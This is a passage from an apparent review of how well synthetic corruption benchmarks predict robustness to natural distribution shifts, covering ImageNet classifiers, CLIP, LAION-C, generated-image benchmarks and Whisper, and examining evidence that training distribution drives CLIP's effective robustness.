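Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation of street scenes, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. They found a correlation of 0.759 between average performance on 15 synthetic corruptions and performance on photographs taken at night or in fog, rain and snow, and on that basis they recommend synthetic corruptions as a reliable proxy. But they compare raw performance, so this correlation, too, may partly reflect that better models do better on both.

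Performance on a single synthetic corruption did not reliably predict performance in the natural condition it imitates. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), but synthetic fog was a poor predictor for real fog (0.349), as were brightness changes for night scenes (0.270). Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than synthetic fog did.

Averaging over severities can also hide differences. *CNS-Bench* reports that the ranking of models changes with the strength of a contrast corruption. In a smaller experiment from 2026, Ponnock found that training methods ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts, though two of the methods had only one training run each.

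### How far the 2020 results reach

The study gives good evidence that the robustness interventions available in 2020 did little for accuracy on newly collected photographs of ImageNet's classes, once standard accuracy is accounted for. It gives much weaker evidence about natural shifts in general. One reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues objected that ImageNet is too carefully curated to contain much natural variation and asked for other datasets. Another thought that ObjectNet should have been the main example instead of ImageNetV2, because its photographs differ from ImageNet's more obviously and by design.

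The second reviewer also pointed out that the paper sometimes reads as if it covered all natural shifts, although the submitted version lacked sketches, night scenes and bad weather. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R during the review, and some interventions raised ρ there, so the negative result already depended on the choice of natural shift. They also list differences between demographic groups and regions among the shifts they did not test.

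The positive result about training data is also incomplete, because the study compares finished networks that differ in architecture, training method and data all at once. It therefore does not show which property of the Instagram images helped, or why other large datasets did not help. Taori and colleagues asked the creators of the Instagram networks what the images contained, but did not get an answer in time for the paper.

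## Whether synthetic tests predict natural robustness in later and larger models

In the 2020 study, robustness to artificial corruptions hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The same year, Hendrycks and colleagues, who created ImageNet-R, concluded that gains on synthetic tests can carry over to real images. The two teams' measurements mostly agree, but the teams differ mainly on which natural shift should be used to judge whether synthetic tests predict natural robustness. That choice matters even more for models like CLIP that learn from images across the web.

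### ImageNet-R and DeepAugment

Hendrycks and colleagues compared four ways to make a classifier more robust: a larger network, self-attention layers (which relate distant parts of an image), pretraining on more data, and diverse data augmentation. They developed a new augmentation technique, DeepAugment, which passes each training image through an image-to-image network, such as one built to compress or enlarge pictures. DeepAugment randomly damages that network, for instance by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign, so the output still shows the same object but with distorted colors and textures. The team made one distorted copy of the training set with each of two such networks and trained a classifier on both copies plus the clean images. They also combined DeepAugment with AugMix, which chains simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colors.

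The table converts their error rates on ImageNet-R to accuracies and adds τ, calculated relative to the plain ResNet-50. Standard accuracy is measured on the same 200 classes.

| Model | Standard accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | – |
| + self-attention | 93.0 | 36.8 | +0.7 |
| + pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 93.0 | 37.2 | +1.1 |
| + speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 | +1.8 |
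| + AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | +5.0 |
| + style transfer | 91.1 | 41.5 | +5.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | +6.1 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | +10.7 |
| + adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | −4.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2 | 41.3 | +5.2 |

DeepAugment with AugMix gained 10.7 points while standard accuracy stayed almost the same, so higher standard accuracy can't explain the gain. Pretraining on about ten times as many labeled images gained only 1.1 points. These results are evidence against the view that only more data helps on natural shifts.

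The team also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. From this they concluded that ImageNet-C is a useful proxy for real corruptions.

Augmentation helped much less on their other two test sets. One contains Google StreetView images of storefronts. A ResNet-50 trained on North American storefronts had an error rate of 27.2% on new images from the same countries and 56.7% on images from France. AugMix lowered the error rate on the French images only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. The other set varies the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothing items. Augmentation helped slightly there, but most of the gains under the shift came with gains on familiar images, as they would for a model on the baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore concluded that no method they tested consistently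 improves robustness.

### The reply from the 2020 study

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their collection and calculated the models' effective robustness, ρ. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had a ρ of 11.2 on ImageNet-R with a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 with a ResNet-50, which confirms the gain. The same models had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The ResNet-50 version had a ρ of 14.2 on the corruptions of ImageNet-C, slightly more than a ResNet-50 trained on four of those corruptions.

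An adversarially trained network with built-in denoising layers had a higher ρ on ImageNet-R than DeepAugment, at 22.7, and a τ of 5.7. If its original model lay on the baseline, its lower standard accuracy reduced its expected ImageNet-R accuracy by about 17 points, and its added effective robustness more than made up for the loss. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table above had a negative τ on the same test set, so adversarial training alone does not reliably produce a positive τ. Some models trained on extra data had an even higher ρ, up to 29.1, but several others trained on large datasets had a ρ close to or below zero. Both teams caution that the Instagram images used to train some of the best models probably include drawings and other renditions.

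Across all models with interventions or extra data, robustness to corruptions (r = 0.35) and to adversarial attacks (r = 0.30) correlated only weakly with ρ on ImageNet-R. But among interventions without adversarial training, corruption robustness had a correlation of 0.76 with ρ, accounting for about 58% of the variation between models. For this group, a corruption benchmark would have predicted performance on renditions fairly well.

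Hendrycks and colleagues were responding to an early version of the 2020 study. The hypothesis they reject, as they describe it, is that robustness interventions cannot help with natural shifts, and DeepAugment's result on ImageNet-R is enough to refute it. In the final paper, Taori and colleagues make a weaker claim, that current interventions are often but not always ineffective and that averages over synthetic tests don't measure natural robustness comprehensively. The ImageNet-R result does not refute this claim. The blurry photographs also cannot validate ImageNet-C as a general proxy for natural robustness, because they are good evidence about blur but little evidence about other natural shifts.

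### Why the answer depends on the natural shift

Texture is the most likely reason that augmentation helped on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNetV2. Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. A sculpture or embroidery of an object keeps its outline but changes its surface, and DeepAugment and style transfer change the training images in a similar way. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs of objects with their usual textures, so learning to ignore texture helps little there. French storefronts differ from American ones in architecture and design, which none of these augmentations imitate.

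This suggests that a synthetic test can predict a natural shift when both change the same property of the images. The correlation between adversarial attacks and worst-frame accuracy in the 2020 study is consistent with this. But a synthetic test may not predict the natural condition it is named after, as Agnihotri and colleagues found with synthetic and real fog. Researchers therefore need some real images of a condition before they can trust its synthetic version.

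### CLIP on corruptions and on natural shifts

Pretrained models make it possible to test whether robustness to natural shifts comes with robustness to synthetic ones, because they do well on natural shifts without any training against corruptions. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, zero-shot CLIP models close up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds a similar advantage for most later CLIP models on five natural shifts. Many studies of this advantage, including *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), leave out synthetic shifts.

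*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* tests CLIP on both synthetic and natural shifts. It compares each zero-shot CLIP model with a standard classifier that has the same type of image network. The table shows the results for both ResNet-50 models and the difference between them. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches), it shows only the difference. On the shifted test sets, this difference is τ.

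| Test set | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | Difference | Difference, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | −16.3 | −15.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7 | 52.6 | −10.1 | −15.4 |
| ObjectNet | 35.8 | 39.8 | +4.1 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8 | 22.8 | +21.9 | −2.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2 | 35.5 | +13.3 | +9.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1 | 60.5 | +25.5 | +24.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 39.2 | 26.7 | −12.5 | −10.5 |
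| Stylized images | 20.2 | 12.7 | −7.5 | −13.4 |
| Misleading words added | 68.7 | 22.6 | −46.1 | −30.0 |

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* concludes that CLIP is robust to natural shifts but loses robustness under synthetic ones. Its table supports a narrower conclusion, because CLIP's gains in relative robustness (τ) are large and consistent only on the two test sets of renditions and sketches. The paper states that CLIP improves τ on every natural shift except ImageNetV2, but this is true only of the two CLIP ResNets. CLIP with ViT-B/32 is also less accurate than the standard model on ImageNet-A and both video sets, and about as accurate on ObjectNet.

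Standard accuracy matters a lot here because zero-shot CLIP starts about 15 points behind on ImageNet. An ordinary model with the same standard accuracy as CLIP ResNet-50 would score about 47% on ImageNetV2, according to the line that Baek and colleagues fitted. CLIP scores 52.6%, so its effective robustness (ρ) is about 5.5, even though its relative robustness (τ) is −10.1.

A similar correction changes the conclusion about ImageNet-C. Two small ordinary networks in Taori and colleagues' collection, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet, have standard accuracies of 58.2% and 60.6% and average 20.2% and 23.6% under corruption. CLIP ResNet-50's 26.7% on ImageNet-C doesn't look low beside these averages, though the comparison is rough because they cover more corruptions than ImageNet-C does. CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 40.3% on ImageNet-C, slightly more than the standard ResNet-50, although its standard accuracy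 is 12.7 points lower. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* notes that CLIP's effective robustness is comparable to that of standard models and that the considerable loss is in relative robustness. Its main finding of a robustness drop is therefore misleading for anyone who wants to separate robustness from accuracy.

The ImageNet-C results also do not show that CLIP's training improves robustness to corruptions. The standard ViT-B/32 beats the standard ResNet-101 by 6.7 points, and their CLIP versions differ by a similar 8.2 points. Standard accuracy differs by less than two points within each pair, so much of the transformer's advantage probably comes from its architecture or other training choices rather than from CLIP's use of captions.

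CLIP is clearly worse by both measures on only one synthetic shift in the table, misleading words. For this test, the team wrote the name of a wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet image. The standard ResNet-50 lost 7.5 points and predicted the written class for 0.03% of images, while CLIP ResNet-50 lost 37 points and predicted it for 40.4%. Low standard accuracy could not explain a loss this large. CLIP learns to match images with text, and words inside an image influence that match. Neither ImageNet-C nor the usual natural test sets would have revealed this weakness.

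*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) reports that CLIP models have a stronger shape bias than ImageNet classifiers but are less accurate on stylized images, in which a style-transfer network has replaced the texture. The paper measures shape bias on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, as the share of correct answers that follow the shape. This share does not measure how many answers are correct, so the two results are compatible.

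### Corruptions that are already on the web

Synthetic tests have another problem with web-trained models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as blur, noise and compression, are no longer new to these models. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C, which is meant to test models on unfamiliar corruptions, may therefore show only that a model saw them in training.

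This contradicts the explanation in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, which suggests that CLIP may do poorly on synthetic shifts because its training data lacks such images. Neither paper measures how common corrupted images are in CLIP's training set, which OpenAI has not released. The results for JPEG compression suggest that exposure to a corruption during training is not enough by itself. Compressed images are very common on the web, yet CLIP ResNet-50 trails the standard network by 21 points on JPEG compression, its largest deficit on any of the 15 corruptions, compared with 6 points on the contrast corruption.

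Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", producing more than 130,000 images. They also showed distorted images to 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose one of 16 icons. The table compares the best human score for each distortion with the best score among the 18 models for which the paper lists full results.

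| Distortion | What it does | Best human | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar color | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image and its color channels | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short line segments | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other images | 35.7 | 53.4 |
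| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 63.4 | 98.6 |

Averaged over the six distortions, the best model scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human scores and 47.0% for the average person. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% combines scores from several people. Among general-purpose models, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have made real progress with unexpected inputs and now match or outperform people.

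The result does not show that models recognize distorted objects better than people do. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that models then rely on what remains of the background. Relying on the background helps on this benchmark but would hurt on images with misleading backgrounds. The models also outperform people most on distortions that cover the object or change its brightness, while people and the best models perform similarly on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines.

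The evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C is reasonable but indirect. Models score lower on LAION-C, but a test can be harder without being less familiar. The LAION-C team set the highest distortion strengths so that people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. The team also compared both datasets with LAION using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images lie in a network's internal representation. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the team's argument, although a stronger version of a familiar distortion could also increase the distance.

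A training experiment gives a better idea of how much exposure matters. A large CLIP-based model's accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6% after training on images with the LAION-C distortions, while its accuracy on clean images from the 16 classes fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The distorted images evidently still contained enough information to classify them, but the model had not learned to use it. If training on a few hundred thousand distorted images can raise a score by 42 points, familiarity with the distortions could easily account for differences between models on an older benchmark.

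Li and colleagues do not calculate ρ, but the ImageNet accuracies they list allow a rough check on whether CLIP-style pretraining helps. All the models below were also trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, on LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labeled ImageNet-21K images | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP, on LAION | 87.6 | 42.3 |
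| BEiT-v2-L/16 | Predicting hidden image patches | 87.4 | 47.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, by OpenAI | 88.3 | 57.8 |

At nearly equal standard accuracy, the first CLIP-pretrained model scores 10.7 points lower than a model that learned from labeled images, and the second scores 5.4 points lower than BEiT. These pairs also differ in patch size, architecture or image resolution, so the gaps can't be attributed to pretraining alone. But they are no evidence that web-scale image–text training by itself produces effective robustness to unfamiliar distortions. The largest CLIP-based models do well, but so do other large models.

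Finally, the two synthetic benchmarks, ImageNet-C and LAION-C, rank models differently. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the benchmarks (Kendall's coefficient) was 0.66, which means that they rank roughly one pair of models in six in opposite order. A model's rank on ImageNet-C therefore only partly predicts its rank even on other synthetic distortions.

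### Generated images

Image generators offer a compromise between realism and control. *CNS-Bench* uses Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, to produce 14 changes of weather or style at five strengths each. For each ImageNet class and each change, the team trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights. If θ stands for the original weights and θ_LoRA for the adjustments, the generator uses

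θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

For example, raising s gradually adds more snow. The adapter stays off during the early steps of generation, when the overall layout forms, so the object and scene remain similar while their appearance changes. The team can then find each image's failure point, the lowest s at which a classifier misclassifies the image.

These images don't quite fit either category used by Taori and colleagues, because they are neither photographs nor altered versions of existing photographs. It makes most sense to treat them as synthetic, since researchers create them to test robustness and control the strength of the change. Even when the snow looks realistic, they are not a sample of what a camera would record. Unlike an ImageNet-C corruption, the change has no exact formula, so an adapter for snow may also alter the light or the background.

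The generator itself introduces errors. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of unshifted images made with a simple text prompt, and 74% after the team adapted the generator to make images more like ImageNet's. Standard accuracy in such a test should therefore come from unshifted generated images, not ImageNet photographs. Otherwise, the measured effect of snow would include the difference between real and generated images.

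Strong changes can also destroy the object in an image. *CNS-Bench* removes such images with an automatic filter, which caught 88% of them in a hand-labeled sample and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. An earlier kind of filter, based only on how well CLIP matches an image to its text, caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good images. Many of those were hard images, and removing them made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was.

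The newer filter is fairer but may still bias comparisons with pretrained models. Three of its four checks use CLIP, and the fourth uses DINOv2, a self-supervised network, meaning that it was trained on images without labels. The filter discards an image that fails two checks. The team avoided ImageNet-trained networks so that the filter would not favor the classifiers under test. But when CLIP is under test, the filter may remove some of the images that CLIP is most likely to misclassify. The same concern applies, less directly, to the finding that self-supervised pretraining gives more robustness than supervised pretraining on a larger dataset. Human labels for a sample of the discarded images would show how much the filter affects the results for each type of model.

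*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) also uses generated images in its audit of 22 vision-language models. An algorithm evolved text prompts over eight generations, keeping those whose images a classifier most often misclassified, such as prompts for dogs in odd colors and poses on a foggy day. The paper calls the resulting images natural adversarial examples. Because this selection process resembles an attack, a low score on the images is weak evidence of how often a model would fail on ordinary photographs, even though the scenes may look natural.

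The audit's comparison of ordinary CLIP with "robust CLIP" is more relevant. The robust models, which are CLIP models trained further against adversarial perturbations, scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. Ordinary CLIP scored higher on both. Robustness to pixel-level attacks therefore did not carry over to these unmodified photographs, consistent with the 2020 results for ImageNet classifiers. It is unclear how much of the loss reflects lower robustness rather than lower accuracy in general. Jia and colleagues describe ImageNet accuracy as comparable across models, but they also observe that robust variants often lose performance on standard benchmarks, and they fit no baseline. The result is good evidence that relative robustness (τ) is negative, but it is only suggestive about effective robustness (ρ).

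### Conclusions that change with the shift

Whether CLIP is more robust than a standard classifier depends on both the shift and the measure. On renditions and sketches, CLIP scores higher on both effective robustness (ρ) and relative robustness (τ). On new photographs like those in ImageNetV2, its ρ is higher but its τ is lower. On common corruptions, its τ is also lower, while its ρ is probably near zero or positive, depending on the network. When an image contains misleading words, CLIP scores far lower on both measures.

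Even within ordinary photographs, a model's relative performance depends on what is unusual about the image. Tu and colleagues compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet models on ImageNet-X, a version of the ImageNet test set with labels for features such as pose and lighting. For each feature, they plotted accuracy on the affected images against overall accuracy, which applies effective robustness to parts of a single test set. CLIP models did better than other models with similar overall accuracy when the object was unusual in color, shape, texture or size, or belonged to an unusual subcategory. They did worse when the pose was unusual or only part of the object was visible. This fits CLIP's large lead on renditions and its small or absent lead on ObjectNet, which deliberately varies rotation and viewpoint.

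The best training data also depends on the feature. CLIP models trained on LAION were better with unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data were better with unusual backgrounds and poses. The ranking of architectures may also reverse between two kinds of synthetic test. On ImageNet-C, CLIP's vision transformers beat its ResNets at similar standard accuracy. But Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models with convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, were more stable than those with transformers in tests of 3D awareness, which include corruptions that account for a scene's depth. A developer who relies on ImageNet-C to choose a pretrained model for a camera that moves through a scene could therefore pick the wrong architecture.

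## Why CLIP and other web-trained models rise above the baseline

In the 2020 study by Taori and colleagues, no network rose more than about two points above the ImageNetV2 baseline, even after pretraining on a billion images. A year later, CLIP rose almost six points above it, and much further above the baselines for other test sets. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so researchers could not tell from the size of the gain what had caused it.

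### CLIP's effective robustness

The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compares its best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both have a standard accuracy of 76.2%, so standard accuracy can't explain the differences in the table.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
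| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The line that Baek and colleagues fitted predicts a score of 64.3% on ImageNetV2 for an ordinary model at this level of standard accuracy, which is exactly what ResNet-101 scores. CLIP scores 5.8 points higher than ResNet-101, so its effective robustness, ρ, is also 5.8 points. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues describe the same result in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* as a drop of 6 points for CLIP, against 12 for most ImageNet models. CLIP thus closes about half of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-Sketch, it closes about 69% of the gap. The reduction of up to 75% mentioned earlier is an average over seven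 natural shifts.

The other three test sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so the 76.2% is not the right standard accuracy for them. CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because it has fewer classes to choose from. The figure for ImageNet-A also exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the ResNet-50 used to filter that test set and probably shares many of its mistakes.

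Some of CLIP's advantage on the video sets comes from letting users choose the class names, which has little to do with recognizing images under a shift. An ImageNet classifier has no "person" class, so researchers combine its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. With CLIP, they can write "person" in the caption. Using each test set's own class names raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on the YouTube videos and 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid, but by only 2.3 on ObjectNet. It raised average effective robustness by 5 points.

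OpenAI's announcement of CLIP compares ordinary classifiers to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions. CLIP did not train on ImageNet's training set, so it had less opportunity to learn patterns that hold only there. It also loses most of its robustness advantage when developers adapt it to ImageNet. The CLIP paper cautions that comparing CLIP with ordinary classifiers does not prove that training on ImageNet makes them fragile, because CLIP's large and varied dataset, or its use of captions, could have made it more robust.

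### Whisper and speech recognition

OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper is a similar case outside vision. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), it was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio with sometimes inaccurate transcripts. The paper that introduced it, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), measures its effective robustness using LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of read speech, as the reference test set. The score is the word error rate, so lower is better.

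Whisper was not trained on LibriSpeech's training data. Its largest version and a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech both have an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings. On 13 other test sets, the wav2vec 2.0 model's error rate averages 29.3% and Whisper's averages 12.8%. Whisper's error rate is lower on every one of them, with an average relative reduction of 55.2%. On Common Voice, for example, it is 9.0%, compared with 29.9% for the wav2vec 2.0 model. The difference is smallest on LibriSpeech's harder recordings, where the rates are 5.2% and 6.2%. Of the 13 sets, these recordings are the closest to the wav2vec 2.0 model's training data.

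The Whisper paper also compares both kinds of model with a person. Models trained on LibriSpeech match or beat the person on LibriSpeech but make about twice as many errors as the person on other datasets, while the best Whisper models roughly match the person on both. The paper attributes this to a difference in preparation. People usually take such a test without practicing on data from the same source, whereas models have usually trained on such data, so the same score measures different abilities. Only one person took part, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

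The scoring may favor Whisper. Before counting errors, the team standardized spelling and formatting with rules they developed by looking for cases where ordinary scoring penalized Whisper unfairly. On several datasets, these rules cut the measured error rate by up to half. The team applied them to both models, which limits the bias, but acknowledged that the rules might suit Whisper's style better.

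Whisper also did well on a synthetic shift, in which recorded pub noise was added to LibriSpeech. Many LibriSpeech-trained models were more accurate than Whisper when the noise was quiet, but all of them were less accurate when it was loud (a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels). Web audio probably contains plenty of background chatter, so the noise may not have been new to Whisper. As with CLIP, the amount, source and labeling of the training data all differ between the models, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

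### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues tried to separate these changes for CLIP. They considered five possible causes of its robustness:

- the size of the training set
- the training distribution, meaning the kinds of images it contains
- the use of language during training
- the use of language in the prompts at test time
- the contrastive loss, CLIP's objective of matching images with their texts

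The researchers ruled out dataset size as the cause by citing earlier experiments in which training on smaller random samples of a dataset changed models' accuracy but kept them on the baseline. This is reasonable, but those experiments used datasets much smaller than CLIP's 400 million images. The researchers tested the other possible causes with new experiments.

### The same images with captions or class labels

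To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and the text people originally posted with them. ImageNet has labels but no captions, but many of its images came from Flickr, and an older release listed the web address of every image. The team started with 14,197,122 addresses, kept the Flickr images in ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, matched them to the standard training set and removed offensive text. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images with their original titles, descriptions and tags. The text includes the correct class name for 94% of them.

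The team then trained the image network of CLIP's ResNet-50 version either with captions and the contrastive loss or with only the class labels. The classifier trained on labels reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 31.5% for the model trained on captions, so comparing their accuracies under distribution shift directly would be unfair. But the team also trained classifiers on parts of the dataset, which allows a comparison between models with similar standard accuracy.

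| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Original captions | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Class labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Original captions, OpenAI's text network | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Class labels, 60% of images | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
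| Class labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| Template captions | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

The first caption model's standard accuracy is about halfway between those of the 30% and 40% rows. Compared with accuracies interpolated between those rows, the caption model is 1.0 to 1.4 points less accurate on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and 2.2 points more accurate on ObjectNet. Captions may therefore help slightly on ObjectNet, but the gain is far smaller than CLIP's.

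To test whether half a million captions were too few to learn much from language, the team replaced the untrained text network with the one from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, and kept it fixed. Standard accuracy rose to 38.3%, but the model stayed close to the classifiers' trend.

The team also replaced the captions with templates such as "A photo of a [class name]." These contain no more information than a class label, so comparing the model trained on them with the classifier mostly tests the training method. The model trained on templates was slightly more accurate than the classifier on ImageNet but less accurate on all four shifted test sets.

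A template model trained with more data augmentation reached 59.0% on ImageNet, almost the same as the 59.9% that *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* reports for OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which has the same architecture and was also trained with a contrastive loss. But the template model scores only 18.3% on ImageNet-R and 16.1% on ObjectNet, while CLIP scores 60.5% and 39.8%. Small differences would mean little because the numbers come from different papers, but these gaps are too large to dismiss. The models differ mainly in their training images and text, and the other ImageNet-Captions experiments suggest that the text contributes little.

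*Interpreting CLIP* later reached the same conclusion about ImageNet-Captions. CLIP models trained on it were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

### Web images without a language model

If the images explain the robustness, a model trained on varied images without captions should also be robust. Fang and colleagues tested this with YFCC-15M, a set of 14,829,396 Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. They searched the text for the names of ImageNet classes and kept only the images whose text named exactly one. That class became the image's label, and they discarded the text. This left 1,694,125 images, or 11.4%, in 953 classes. For example, a photograph described as showing the ruins of a church received the label "church".

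These classes had between 1 and 280,351 images each, and a network trained only on these images reached at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The team therefore started from a network that had learned from all the YFCC-15M images using SimCLR, a method that uses no text and teaches a network to give similar representations to two distorted versions of the same image. They then trained it for one pass through the labeled images, showing each class equally often.

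The model without language performed similarly to CLIP. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under the shifts, while a CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. If the averages cover the four shifted test sets in the table above, both models score about 4.5 points higher under the shifts than we would expect from a classifier trained on ImageNet-Captions with the same standard accuracy. This estimate is rough because the YFCC models are vision transformers and the ImageNet-Captions models are ResNets, though architecture had little effect on effective robustness in earlier studies.

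The experiment shows that robustness does not require a network that processes language, although people's words still determined the labels. Both ImageNet-Captions and YFCC-15M come from Flickr, so taking images from a photo-sharing site is not enough by itself to produce robustness. ImageNet's creators searched for particular classes and had workers confirm that each image showed the right object, while YFCC-15M is a much less selective sample of what people uploaded. This difference in selection is a plausible reason for the gap, but the study does not test it directly.

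### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Zero-shot classification also uses language, because a user writes the captions for each class. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments on a trained CLIP model, changing the wording of the class names, the number of synonyms and the number of templates. In some, they surrounded the class name with random words. A few choices raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's predictions with random guesses had the same effect, as it does for ordinary models.

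To test the contrastive loss separately, Fang and colleagues looked at SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three methods that learn from images without labels. Models trained with these methods on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, did better but remained far below CLIP. They do not know why MAE helps. It may be an exception, because its gain cannot come from more varied images.

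These experiments are strong evidence that the training distribution explains the higher robustness. Changing the text, prompts or loss on the same images left models near the ImageNet trend, while training on YFCC-15M instead raised them above it, with or without a language network. Language still mattered indirectly, because captions already exist for hundreds of millions of web images and nobody has to sort those images into classes first.

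The conclusion is less certain for OpenAI's own models, because most of the controlled comparisons involve models with ImageNet accuracies of 30% to 50%, and OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. "Training distribution" is also a broad term that covers viewpoints, artistic styles, class balance and much else.

### Mixing web sources

Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to a more diverse training distribution, which might suggest collecting data from as many places as possible. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested that idea by training CLIP models on six sources, with 5 to 15 million images from each: Flickr (YFCC), Reddit (RedCaps), Wikipedia (WIT), the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web, LAION and Conceptual Captions.

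No source was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others. On ImageNetV2, however, all six sources gave the same trend line, so a researcher who tested only on that shift would have concluded that the source makes no difference.

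The team then combined 7.5 million images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. The robustness of the resulting models fell between that of models trained on either source alone. Using all 30 million images gave the same intermediate trend line, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's trend to the other's.

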